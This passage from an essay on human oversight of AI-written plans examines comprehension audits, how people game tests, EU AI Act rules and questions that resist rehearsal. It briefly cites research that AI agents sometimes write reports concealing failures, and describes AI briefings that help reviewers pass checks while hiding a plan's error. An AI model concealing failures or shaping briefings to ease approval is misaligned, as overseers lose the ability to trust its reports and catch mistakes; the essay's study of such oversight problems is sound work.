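Audits that find one failure can still miss most of the others. Suppose a company completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody adequately understands 250 of them. Seventeen random audits would include about four of the 250, and would stop about two if half passed by rehearsing. The audits would therefore mainly alert the company to a problem and give everyone a reason to understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the second effect partly because of a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in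 which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### The missing pilot

Nobody has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors would conduct at least 22 audits, with no power to halt releases. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding and setting up access. If 10 percent of contributions would fail, 22 audits have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If half of the failures are hidden, the chance falls to 68 percent.

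One requirement for success is that the two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90 percent of the time. This would test whether the grading criteria are clear, but both auditors could believe the same rehearsed answer. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found few gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits missed misunderstandings.

They could find out with the test suggested earlier for the NYU exam, in which volunteers present someone else's work as their own. The volunteers would study an AI-written briefing for as long as the notice period allows, and the auditors wouldn't know which teams were genuine. Afterwards, the volunteers could be asked, for example, to fix a new bug in the code, so that those who had come to understand the work could be counted separately.

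The auditors would also need more access to staff than some AI companies now give outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to assess risks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. One of the four organizations, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists questions about whether models undermine human control and whether anyone would notice, but none about how well staff understand their work.

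Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A comprehension auditor would need to summon whoever was responsible for a contribution and report what that person couldn't explain, whether or not the company agreed.

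### A minimum level of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues build on an earlier proposal for checks without AI. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that people accountable for AI-assisted work must keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. Someone above this threshold can find errors in a plausible answer, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and alert others. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another. Someone below the threshold may go on approving the AI's work but can no longer oversee it.

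Lin and colleagues expect oversight to fail suddenly, because gaps in people's understanding go unnoticed while an AI works well and only show when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it and don't say at what point oversight would fail in any particular job. They ask each institution to specify what its staff must understand, how to check this without AI, and what a collapse of understanding would look like.

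Some of the suggested checks are more practical than an audit meeting. A software engineer might have to diagnose a bug planted in the code by the examiner, and a doctor might have to find errors inserted into a patient's chart. The water utility could likewise give its engineer a copy of the pump plan, altered so that the third stage updates two stations that back each other up, and ask whether to approve it. The engineer couldn't pass just by explaining the plan fluently.

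The audits test whether people understood a contribution when they approved it, while the periodic drills that Lin and colleagues want would test what people can do now. Someone who studied hard the week before could legitimately pass a drill. If a drill shows that someone depends entirely on AI, the institution could make the AI do less, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to people who can handle it.

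Lin and colleagues also want AI tools to prompt users to think during everyday work, for example by asking for their main assumptions before giving an answer. They describe six ways in which this can go wrong:

| Failure | What happens | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ritualization | Users give generic replies to get past the prompts | Ask selectively, and about the particular case |
| Too much friction | Users skip the checks or avoid the system | Ask only when something is new, uncertain or high-stakes |
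| Explanation theater | The AI's reasons persuade users instead of helping them find errors | Show assumptions, missing evidence and ways to fail |
| Mismatched incentives | The employer rewards speed, so checking is costly for staff | Treat time spent on checking as good performance |
| Misleading confidence | Confident wording makes users stop checking too early | Show uncertainty and limits |
| One size for all | Novices and experts get the same prompts | Adapt the prompts to the user's skill |

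Ritualization most resembles rehearsal. If the utility's software prompted the engineer for assumptions before every plan, the engineer might soon type "all stations operating normally" each time without checking. Lin and colleagues see this as a rational response to an employer that values speed, and doubt that a better interface alone would prevent it.

Audits should be less likely than daily prompts to become a ritual, because they are rare and the auditors write a new agenda for each contribution. But the list of topics is fixed, so a team could still learn a standard speech about the tradeoffs it considered. The mismatch in incentives is harder to fix. An AI company could promise never to punish anyone for a failed audit but still promote the researchers who produce the most, which would give researchers little reason to spend an afternoon reading code that an agent wrote.

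## How checks on reviewers of AI plans would degrade

An AI company benefits when its staff pass a comprehension audit, and the water utility benefits when its engineer passes the pump check, because a failure delays the work. Employers who benefit in this way have sometimes helped their staff pass. The guards at an American nuclear weapons plant are a useful example because their tests included realistic exercises as well as written questions.

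### Guards who knew which wall to defend

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium and dismantles nuclear weapons. In June 2003 its guards took a performance test against simulated attackers. The test was meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan, according to *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General. Shortly before the test, two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of all four attack scenarios.

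This had apparently happened before. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New*, a post by a government watchdog group, quotes what people at the site told the inspectors about earlier tests. Guards had learned in advance which building and wall the attackers would go for, what their target was, and whether they would use a diversion. According to *Guards cheated nuke security drills* (2004), managers also replaced less prepared guards with the best-prepared ones.

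The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the plant had paid the guards' employer, Wackenhut, $2.2 million in award fees and rated its work "outstanding" for the period through July 2003. A Wackenhut executive said the two people were filling in for absent supervisors, who had reviewed the same material two weeks earlier. If that is right, supervisors may have seen the plans routinely, which would make the leak look more innocent but wouldn't make the test more realistic.

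In August 2012, a month after a security breach at Y-12, the Department of Energy planned to give the guards a written test. The day before, an official found a copy in one of the guard contractor's patrol cars, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The department canceled the test and rewrote it. The contractor said its employees meant no harm by distributing the questions. It later lost the job of guarding the site, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). The leak is well established, but there is much less evidence that anyone intended to cheat.

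### The cases compared

The table sets the 2003 test beside earlier cases:

| Check | Who gamed it, and how | At stake | What revealed it | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading questions | Students in experiments, by test-wiseness | Nothing | Withholding the passages | 36 to 43% right, against 20% by chance |
| Pilots' written exams | Applicants, by preknowledge | A certificate | Completion times; a retest with altered questions | Scores 14 to 23 points lower on changed data and new questions |
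| Airline simulator checks | Pilots and instructors, by rehearsing standard scenarios | Permission to keep flying | The same emergencies in unfamiliar forms | All correct on familiar forms, frequent trouble on others |
| One district's math test | Teachers, by reallocation and coaching | The schools' standing | An older test of the same content | Seven academic months |
| Missile officers' monthly test | Officers, by sharing answers | Promotion | Phones examined in a drug investigation | 79 of about 190 cheated or knew |
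| EY's ethics exams | Auditors, by sharing answer keys | A license | A colleague's report | 49 people |
| Three Mile Island licensing exam | Two shift supervisors, by copying | Licenses and the plant's restart | Matching answers | Two people |
| English speaking tests | Candidates, by reciting templates | University places and visas | Raters' suspicions | Unknown |
| KPMG Australia's internal tests | Staff, by using AI | Required training | Monitoring tools | 28 people in a year |
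| Y-12 performance test, 2003 | Guards and managers, by preknowledge | Award fees | An official inspection | Unknown |

The last column mixes two kinds of evidence. In some cases, researchers gave people a second, different test and measured how far scores fell. In others, investigators found shared answers and counted the people who broke the rules, many of whom might have passed without cheating. Neither number is *g*, the probability that a person who doesn't understand the material passes anyway. The cases can therefore suggest which way *g* will move for reviewers of AI plans, but not how high it will go.

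People usually discovered the problem through a different test, a colleague or luck, and rarely from good scores. An organization that looks only at its pass rate is unlikely to notice that its check has stopped working.

The cases differ most in who gamed the checks. Auditors and missile officers shared answers with one another, and knew or should have known that this was forbidden. Teachers and flight instructors mostly broke no rules. They taught what they expected to be on the test, and some of that teaching was useful. Rules against cheating would do little to prevent teaching to the test, which is probably the more likely form of gaming at the water utility.

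### A forecast for the water utility

This forecast is an inference from these cases, since nobody appears to have followed a check on reviewers of AI plans for several years. Suppose the utility's AI writes about fifty plans a year, for pumps, valves, chlorine dosing and repairs. An engineer must answer ten new questions before approving each plan.

The reviewers would probably learn the question types first. After a dozen plans, they would expect questions about the order of the stages, the waiting time and returning to the old settings. They would look for those points and skim the rest, as teachers neglected topics that New York's math tests kept leaving out. An engineer with three plans to read by Friday may do this without cheating, simply by starting with the parts that earlier questions covered.

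Next, the employer would circulate model answers. A manager who sees good engineers fail on badly worded questions might collect the best answers to earlier checks and share them as a study aid. Whoever leaked the test at Y-12 may have had similarly good intentions. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reports that examiners gave a Department of Energy bodyguard unit advance notice of its tests and drilled it on the correct answers. The unit also got automatic passing grades on sections it hadn't completed. The inspector general concluded that the unit's 2011 and 2012 tests were compromised.

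In the third step, which is newer, the AI that wrote the plan could also write the reviewer a two-page briefing arranged around the questions that usually come up. The nearest precedent is KPMG Australia, where staff used AI in internal tests, but that AI hadn't written the material they were supposed to learn. The reviewer could get such a briefing without asking for help with the check. "Summarize what I need to know before I approve this" would be enough, particularly if the AI could see the earlier checks.

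*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people oversee AI agents. In one study it cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Other work found that agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures. A reviewer who relies on a briefing about the plan is one step further removed from the agent's work than one who reads the plan itself.

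Suppose the AI has overlooked that stations 14 and 15 are each other's backup, and schedules both for the third stage. In its briefing, the AI states that the stations in each stage can safely go offline together. If the same AI writes the check, the answer key will probably contain the same mistake. An engineer who has read only the briefing understands the AI's account of the plan and gets full marks, but can't catch the error. An engineer who has studied the pipe network and noticed the problem may lose a point, like the pilots who knew the current rule on radioactive leaks.

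This could happen without any intent to deceive. If the utility keeps the briefings that lead to quick approval and drops the others, it selects for briefings that help people pass the check. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop, in which poor oversight becomes part of future systems' training.

Finally, managers would assign the reviewers who pass quickly. Managers at Y-12 chose the best-prepared guards for the tests, and a utility with a backlog has reason to do something similar, because an engineer who reads the briefing and passes in forty minutes can clear far more plans than one who spends a day with the network maps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. The careful engineer may end up reviewing fewer plans even if nobody intended to discourage care.

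These steps could happen in a different order, and some might never happen. The pace is also hard to predict, because in the district that changed its test, math scores recovered within three years but reading scores did not.

### When the pass rate rises

The formula for the value of a pass shows how these steps could affect that value. The example again assumes that 60 percent of reviewers understand the plan (*u* = 0.6) and that those who understand it pass 95 percent of the time (*s* = 0.95). Only *g* changes, and its three values are illustrations rather than estimates.

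| *g* | Pass rate | Share of passers who understand | Share of failers who understand | A pass multiplies the odds of understanding by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 88% | 9% | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 74% | 13% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 89% | 64% | 27% | 1.2 |

The pass rate would climb from 65 to 89 percent without anyone understanding more than before, and the utility's managers might wrongly conclude that their training was working. In the last row, a pass raises the probability that a reviewer understands the plan only from 60 to 64 percent, and more than a quarter of the reviewers who fail understand it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems, whose scores can rise because a test has become easier.

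The effect on safety depends on how much better people who understand a plan are at finding its mistakes. Suppose they catch 80 percent of serious mistakes and reviewers who don't understand it catch 20 percent. With no check, a randomly chosen reviewer would miss 44 percent of serious mistakes, while reviewers who had passed the original check would miss 27 percent. If *g* were 0.8, those who had passed would miss 42 percent, so the utility would get almost no benefit from the check.

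Understanding could also decline. If reviewers read less because the briefing is enough to pass, or if managers favor fast reviewers, *u* might fall to 0.4. With *g* at 0.8, the pass rate would still be 86 percent, but only 44 percent of those who passed would understand the plan. Skills may also erode. The World Economic Forum commentary *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee a task by practicing it, and that AI now gets most of the practice. An engineer who hasn't written an update plan for five years may find it harder to see what is missing from one.

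But better teaching could also raise the pass rate. If it raised *u* to 0.92 while *g* stayed at 0.2, the pass rate would again be 89 percent, and 98 percent of those who passed would understand the plan. Someone who saw only the pass rate couldn't tell this success from the failure in the table's last row.

### Where the analogy is weak

Each AI plan is new, so last month's answers can't leak as the FAA's did. A photo of the questions would help only another engineer reviewing the same plan. This protects against preknowledge, but less well against coaching, because the school district's inflated scores stayed high on new questions of the familiar kind. The utility's questions are safer than the district's if the answers depend on details of the plan. A stock answer about "monitoring under varying demand" would suit many plans, but wouldn't explain why station 14 must come before station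 20.

Reviewers may also care more about the result than people taking an exam do, which should make some of them read carefully however easy the check is. The engineer may live in the city and drink its water, and would probably be called out at night if the pumps stopped. But many student pilots memorized answers even though their own lives were at stake. They may have expected to learn the important material in flight, with an instructor beside them. The engineer might similarly expect the operators to notice any problem during the day between stages.

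An exam certifies a person, often for years, while the pump check concerns one plan. An engineer who fails it loses a day or two rather than a career, and so has less reason to take the risks that EY's auditors took. But fifty plans a year with ten questions each make 500 questions, compared with the 60 on a private pilot's test, so the patterns would be easier to learn. A failure would also mainly hurt the employer rather than the engineer, which makes coaching more likely and secret copying less likely.

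The most important difference may be that AI can teach. An engineer can ask it why the plan updates station 14 first, object to the answer, and keep asking until the reason is clear. In one experiment, novice programmers who had to explain AI-written code were later better at fixing a bug in it than those who used AI freely, though the experiment probably exaggerated the benefit. The same assistant can therefore raise *u* for an engineer who uses it to explore the plan and *g* for one who uses it only to prepare for the ten questions.

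The utility could also have people exercise some of their judgment earlier. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people can't usefully approve every action of an AI agent that takes many small steps. They propose that people set the agent's rules and limits beforehand, decide when it must ask for help, and revise the rules after inspecting what it did. A rule that no stage may include two stations that back each other up would have stopped the faulty plan, even if its reviewer had read only the briefing. Someone would still have to understand the network well enough to think of the rule and to notice when a new kind of plan needs another one.

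### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers what people who oversee high-risk AI systems should understand. High-risk systems under the Act include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in a water supply, though a tool that only drafts maintenance plans might not count. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed and will start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

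According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides the system must enable its human overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
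- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 separately requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sums up Article 14 as requiring that a human "be able to override", which is more than having a human present. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to understand the system. It doesn't require anyone to test whether they do, or specify how well they should understand a particular output, such as one pump plan.

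*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that overseers have been adequately trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. The alternative is to have overseers work with the system for a while and measure whether they notice and override bad outputs.

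Checklists are cheap enough for small companies to use, but they make it easy to confuse a procedure with its result. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies that use AI in hiring, including whether overseers are adequately trained to recognize the risks. The water utility could answer a question like that with its 89 percent pass rate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as just a duty to notify people. Software doesn't solve this problem either. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many compliance-checking tools stop at the point where a company would have to produce evidence.

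Performance tests come closer to the law's purpose, but they are expensive. Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to design the studies and interpret the results, which may not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests when the system or the staff change. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running a performance test when a checklist leaves doubt. This would save money, but a checklist might never leave any doubt about a utility with a high pass rate and tidy training records.

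The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece written before the Act passed, called for the law to require randomized trials of oversight for each high-risk use. It argued that if people can't correct a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. It cited the writer's own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard bad algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This result is a good reason to doubt that telling people about automation bias is enough.

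In a nonbinding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment. For example, an AI that manages an insulin pump might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor would have to notice the error and give the right dose. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nobody knows the correct answer to many real decisions. A forced error test avoids this problem because the tester knows which outputs are wrong. The test should also include correct outputs, or a doctor could pass by rejecting everything.

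The same guide lists 32 kinds of documents that companies can prepare. For the forced-error mode, it lists manuals that describe the function. The list doesn't specifically include a record of how many errors the overseers caught, so a company could complete it even if its overseers missed every error.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, the German standards body, August 2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The testing clause is less than a page long, so companies will probably have a lot of freedom in how they test.

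That freedom matters because people can game performance tests too. The exercise at Y-12 was a performance test, but some of the guards had seen the attack scenarios beforehand. If a hospital always planted the same kind of wrong insulin dose, its doctors would learn to expect it, as the airline pilots learned to expect their standard emergencies.

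## Writing questions that resist rehearsal

The utility can't stop its reviewers from preparing for its checks, but it can ask questions for which the best preparation is to understand the plan. Examples require a little more detail about the plan. The first stage covers four of the forty stations. Each station stops pumping for two hours while technicians update its controller and its district draws water from a storage tank. The operators must keep every tank at least 30 percent full in case of a fire. If the pressure at an updated station falls more than 10 percent below its usual level, they restore the old software.

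### Three questions that are easy to pass

A manager in a hurry might ask the engineer these questions:

- How long do the operators wait after each stage?
- What is a rollback?
- What are the main risks?

The engineer can answer the first question by searching the document for the word "wait". They can answer the second without the plan, since most people who work with software know that a rollback returns it to the previous version. For the third, they could write "service interruptions, software faults and poor communication, which the plan manages through staging and monitoring". A grader would struggle to mark this wrong because all of it is true.

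Recall questions can be useless even when they are about something a person has just made. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students in a Finnish online course about short programs they had just submitted. Of the 71 students whose program for the first exercise passed its automatic tests, 70 could name its two parameters, the inputs it takes, but 19 gave a wrong or irrelevant answer about where their values came from. Some students may not have tried hard, because the course gave the same few points for any answer, but that was true of both questions.

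### Change a condition

A better question takes something away from the plan: "Suppose the controllers have room for only one copy of the software, so installing the new version deletes the old one. What else would you change?"

An engineer who understands the plan might answer, "We couldn't go back quickly, so I'd keep a spare controller with the old software at each site, and start with one station instead of four." One who has rehearsed might answer, "The plan deals with this through gradual rollout, close monitoring and a return to the old software if anything goes wrong," even though the question has just ruled out a quick return.

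Programming students also find it harder to predict what their code will do than to describe it. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) summarizes earlier studies of students' answers about their own programs. The students got more than 70 percent of questions right about things visible in the code, such as variable names, but only 30 to 50 percent when they had to trace what the program would do. This doesn't prove that prediction questions detect rehearsal, because they may be harder for everyone. The difficulty 747 pilots had with unfamiliar forms of familiar emergencies is better evidence.

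Reviewers would soon notice that the utility's questions often remove a safeguard, and could ask an AI what would happen without each one. Studying that list carefully would teach them something useful about the plan. To make memorizing it less useful, the utility could change two conditions at once, or sometimes change one that makes no difference. For example, if half the controllers were in locked buildings, the technicians would need keys but the plan could stay the same. An engineer who always replies that the operators should monitor more closely would sometimes be wrong.

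### Change the numbers

According to the plan, station 20 can safely stay offline for 4.2 hours. Its 600-cubic-meter tank starts full, and the operators must leave 180 cubic meters for fires. The district uses the other 420 at 100 cubic meters an hour at night. The engineer asks, "How long could the station stay offline if the tank started 80 percent full and the district used 150 cubic meters an hour? Would you go ahead?"

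A good answer is that the tank would start with 480 cubic meters, of which 300 are available, enough for two hours. Since the update also takes two hours, the engineer should wait for a fuller tank or lower demand. A rehearsed answer is "a little over four hours, so there is plenty of time".

When NASA researchers changed the data in this way, student pilots scored 14 points lower. Such questions are also easy to grade consistently because the answer is a number. But an engineer can memorize the calculation (subtract the reserve, then divide by the demand) without knowing when it applies. The next version of the question could therefore add a pipe that brings in 50 cubic meters an hour from a neighboring district. The tank would then lose only 100 cubic meters an hour and last three hours, but the memorized calculation would still give two.

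### Plant an error

The utility can also give the engineer an altered copy of the plan and ask whether to approve it. In this copy, the operators restore the old software only if the *average* pressure across all forty stations falls by more than 10 percent. Suppose the new software halves the pressure at the four stations in the first stage. If all stations normally have similar pressure, the average falls by only 5 percent, so the operators leave the new software running.

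An engineer who understands the rule would point this out and ask for a separate limit for each updated station. One who remembers that the last altered copy put two backup stations in the same stage might check the backups, find nothing wrong and approve the plan.

Airport security has used planted errors for many years. Real weapons are so rare in passengers' bags that screeners get little practice at finding them, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of real luggage. Many airports also judge screeners by how many of these images they find (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners who find too few must take extra training and pass a test before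 they can return to work.

Screeners can learn the images themselves. University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes experiments by the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues in which people searched for guns, knives and scissors. They improved while the same images were repeated, then did much worse on new examples from the same categories. British aviation security had seen the same pattern among working screeners. Smith's group warned that a fixed library could make screeners seem better at finding real weapons than they were. In response, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enlarged its library and planned to add new images periodically.

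However, some of the improvement carries over to new weapons. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 young adults search for knives in 300 X-ray images per session. After four sessions with the same four knives, the share they found had risen from 71 to 80 percent. In a fifth session with four different knives, it fell to 76 percent, so a little over half of the gain carried over. False alarms hardly changed, so the participants had not simply become more willing to report a knife. Practice with planted errors could likewise make the engineer better at finding real ones, even if the improvement is smaller than the engineer's scores suggest.

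A screener could also find some of the fake weapons by looking for signs of editing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images and found that 34 percent had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of images of bags.

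An even easier trick is for the engineer to have a computer highlight every difference between the altered copy and the original. The utility should therefore hand out the altered copy before the engineer sees the original, or also reword many sentences that contain no error. As in a forced-error test, some copies should contain no planted error. Someone must also make sure the altered copy never reaches the technicians.

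None of this helps if managers reveal which copies are tests. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that TSA and contractor officials at the airport had compromised covert tests between August 2003 and May 2004. They tracked the undercover testers on foot and with surveillance cameras, then warned the screeners before the testers arrived. If the utility's managers want quick approvals, someone else should keep the altered copies.

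### Ask what would stop the plan

A fourth kind of question is "What would you have to see during the first stage to stop the update, and how would you know the new software was responsible?"

A good answer might be, "I'd stop if the pumps at an updated station started six times an hour instead of the usual two. First I'd check whether nearby stations with the old software were doing the same, because a burst pipe could affect all of them." A rehearsed answer might be, "We would stop if monitoring revealed any significant anomalies." The rehearsed answer doesn't tell operators which reading to watch or how large a change would be significant.

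*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) gives a reason to ask questions that resist rehearsal. Engelhardt, a physicist who teaches students to direct AI, argues that people must decide for themselves what counts as evidence that the AI's work is correct, because letting the AI decide would be circular. Engelhardt also says students should predict a simulation's result before running it, because a wrong result can produce a plot that looks just as good as a right one.

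This is one teacher's argument and experience. No experiment in the literature covered here separately tests questions about when to stop, so the evidence for them is weaker than for changed data or planted errors. Questions about when to stop are also fairly easy to prepare for, because the plan already gives a 10 percent limit and an AI can list other warning signs. The examiner can make the question harder by giving an ambiguous reading, such as an 8 percent fall in pressure during a heat wave, and asking what the engineer would check next.

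### Follow up on the answer

Suppose the engineer gives the good answer above and proposes comparing the updated station with its neighbors. The examiner can then ask, "What would you compare it with in the fourth stage?" By then, few stations still have the old software. An engineer who understood the purpose of the comparison might suggest the same station's records from similar days before the update. One who had memorized the answer might suggest the neighboring stations again.

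*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports the largest trial of such questions covered here. An AI examined 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel on programs they had submitted for an operating systems course. Students could use AI to write the code. Each examination was a typed conversation of up to 16 minutes, with three main questions about particular lines of the student's code. The AI adjusted the difficulty after each answer and could ask what the program would do with a different input.

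The course's automatic tests barely distinguished between the students. In one exercise, more than 99 percent of those who took the AI examination scored at least 90 out of 100 on the automatic tests, but their examination scores ranged from 15 to 93. In the final exercise, examination scores correlated with students' average degree grades (0.42) but had essentially no correlation with the quality of the code they had submitted. The examination therefore seems to measure something about the student that isn't visible in the code.

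The trial may partly have measured how well students write, since longer answers tended to get higher scores. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation with degree grades only from 0.42 to 0.35, so length wasn't the main reason for the correlation. But no human examiners graded the same students, and the trial had no group known to have rehearsed, so the false pass rate is unknown. One student couldn't explain a command in their own program and misdescribed what it did, but still scored 69. If a single gap could be dangerous, the utility should check each answer rather than rely on the total score.

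People can prepare for an examiner's favorite follow-ups or have an AI answer them. In the 2024 study, Lehtinen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 399 multiple-choice questions about short AI-written programs. GPT-3.5 got 69 percent right and GPT-4 got 88 percent, but only 70 percent on questions that required listing the successive values of a variable. Both models are long out of date. In the Bar-Ilan trial, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, asked the questions and graded the answers. A model that can do this can probably also write good answers.

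Protection against assisted answering has to come from the test conditions. The Bar-Ilan students used a computer that blocked other programs, left their belongings in a corner and sat in view of two cameras. The instructor watched an average of five minutes of each hour of recording and found no violations. Widespread cheating is therefore unlikely, but the instructor could easily have missed a few cases.

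### A routine for the whole check

Before using its questions, the utility should try them on three groups of engineers from outside the utility. The first group answers without the plan, which gives the no-source baseline. The second gets only a two-page AI summary of the plan, which gives a *briefing-only baseline*. The utility should give the AI its earlier checks to use in writing the summary, because real reviewers could do the same. The third group studies the plan. For the question about the planted error, all three groups also see the altered page.

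Suppose each group has 20 engineers and the results are as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

| Question | No plan | Briefing only | Studied the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do the operators wait? | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| What is a rollback? | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| What are the main risks? | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| No room for the old software | 20% | 45% | 90% |
| The tank with new data | 15% | 40% | 85% |
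| The altered pressure rule | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| What would stop the update? | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Follow-up question | 10% | 30% | 85% |

Engineers who had studied the plan and engineers who had only read the briefing would each have about a 90 percent chance of getting all three weak questions right, so a pass on those questions would not distinguish the two groups. The no-source baseline alone would have missed part of the problem, because only about half of the engineers given neither source knew how long the operators wait.

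The five stronger questions do much better, but the result depends on the pass mark:

| Rule for passing | Studied the plan | Briefing only |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five right | 97% | 24% |
| Four of five right | 82% | 5% |
| Four of five right, with a second attempt on new questions | 97% | 10% |

If 60 percent of reviewers have studied the plan and the rest have read only the briefing, 86 percent of those who pass under the first rule have studied it. Under the second rule the share is 96 percent, but nearly a fifth of the reviewers who studied the plan fail. If reviewers get a second attempt with new questions, almost all who studied the plan pass, and the share is still 94 percent. Offering a second attempt is therefore better than lowering the pass mark. These figures treat the answers as independent, so the real false pass rates would probably be higher.

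The utility should then write new questions for every plan and watch for signs that reviewers have learned how it writes them. Suppose three of the five questions in each check follow a familiar pattern and two do not. This mix borrows the idea of audit questions from self-monitoring assessments. Engineers who have never prepared for the utility's checks get 80 percent of the familiar questions right and 75 percent of the unfamiliar ones. After a year, the utility's own reviewers get 90 and 65 percent. Their gap is 25 points instead of 5, so preparation for the familiar patterns probably accounts for about 20 points of it.

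With fifty plans a year, the utility would have 150 answers to familiar questions and 100 to unfamiliar ones. Luck could change the reviewers' gap by about 10 points in either direction, and the comparison group's results would add some uncertainty. After a single month, with only four plans, luck could change the gap by almost 40 points, so the managers shouldn't draw conclusions that early.

The Bar-Ilan results show why such a comparison is useful. In the third exercise, 44 percent of students scored at least 90 in the AI examination, compared with 12 and 7 percent in the first two. Almost all had taken an AI examination before, and the AI drew on only 20 topics, down from 43 and 30. The third exercise also had no automatic tests, so students may have approached it differently. Sarne and colleagues can't tell which of these caused the rise. Questions on topics outside the usual pool could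 have helped show whether students understood more or were just more familiar with the questions.

Finally, the utility should stop using a kind of question if people can answer it from a briefing alone. One possible rule is to drop it once the briefing-only group scores within 20 points of the group that studied the plan. This rule would remove the three weak questions and keep the other five. But with only 20 engineers per group, differences of up to about 30 points could be due to luck, so the utility should combine results from several plans before dropping any questions. It could recruit engineers for these trials a few times a year and, between trials, have a language model answer from the briefing alone.

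### What unpredictability costs

Good questions take time to write. At Bar-Ilan, staff removed about 15 percent of the AI-suggested topics because they were unfair, covered something the exercise didn't require, took too long, or could be answered from the instructions alone. Checking the topics took two to three hours per exercise. That is little time per student when more than 200 take the same examination, but a pump plan might have only one or two reviewers. At the same rate, checking questions for fifty plans a year would take 100 to 150 hours, not counting the time spent asking them. The utility could save time by using the full check only for the plans that could do the most damage, plus a few others chosen at random.

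Unpredictable questions also make results less consistent. When Sarne and colleagues had the AI regrade 50 examinations five times each, a typical examination's scores differed by only one point. But the same student's scores on two examinations covering different exercises had a correlation of only 0.31. They cite a correlation of 0.34 between two short oral examinations that people conducted in another large course. Some of the variation is probably real, because a student can understand one program better than another. The rest comes from which questions the student gets and how well they answer that day. The utility shouldn't judge an engineer's general competence by a single check.

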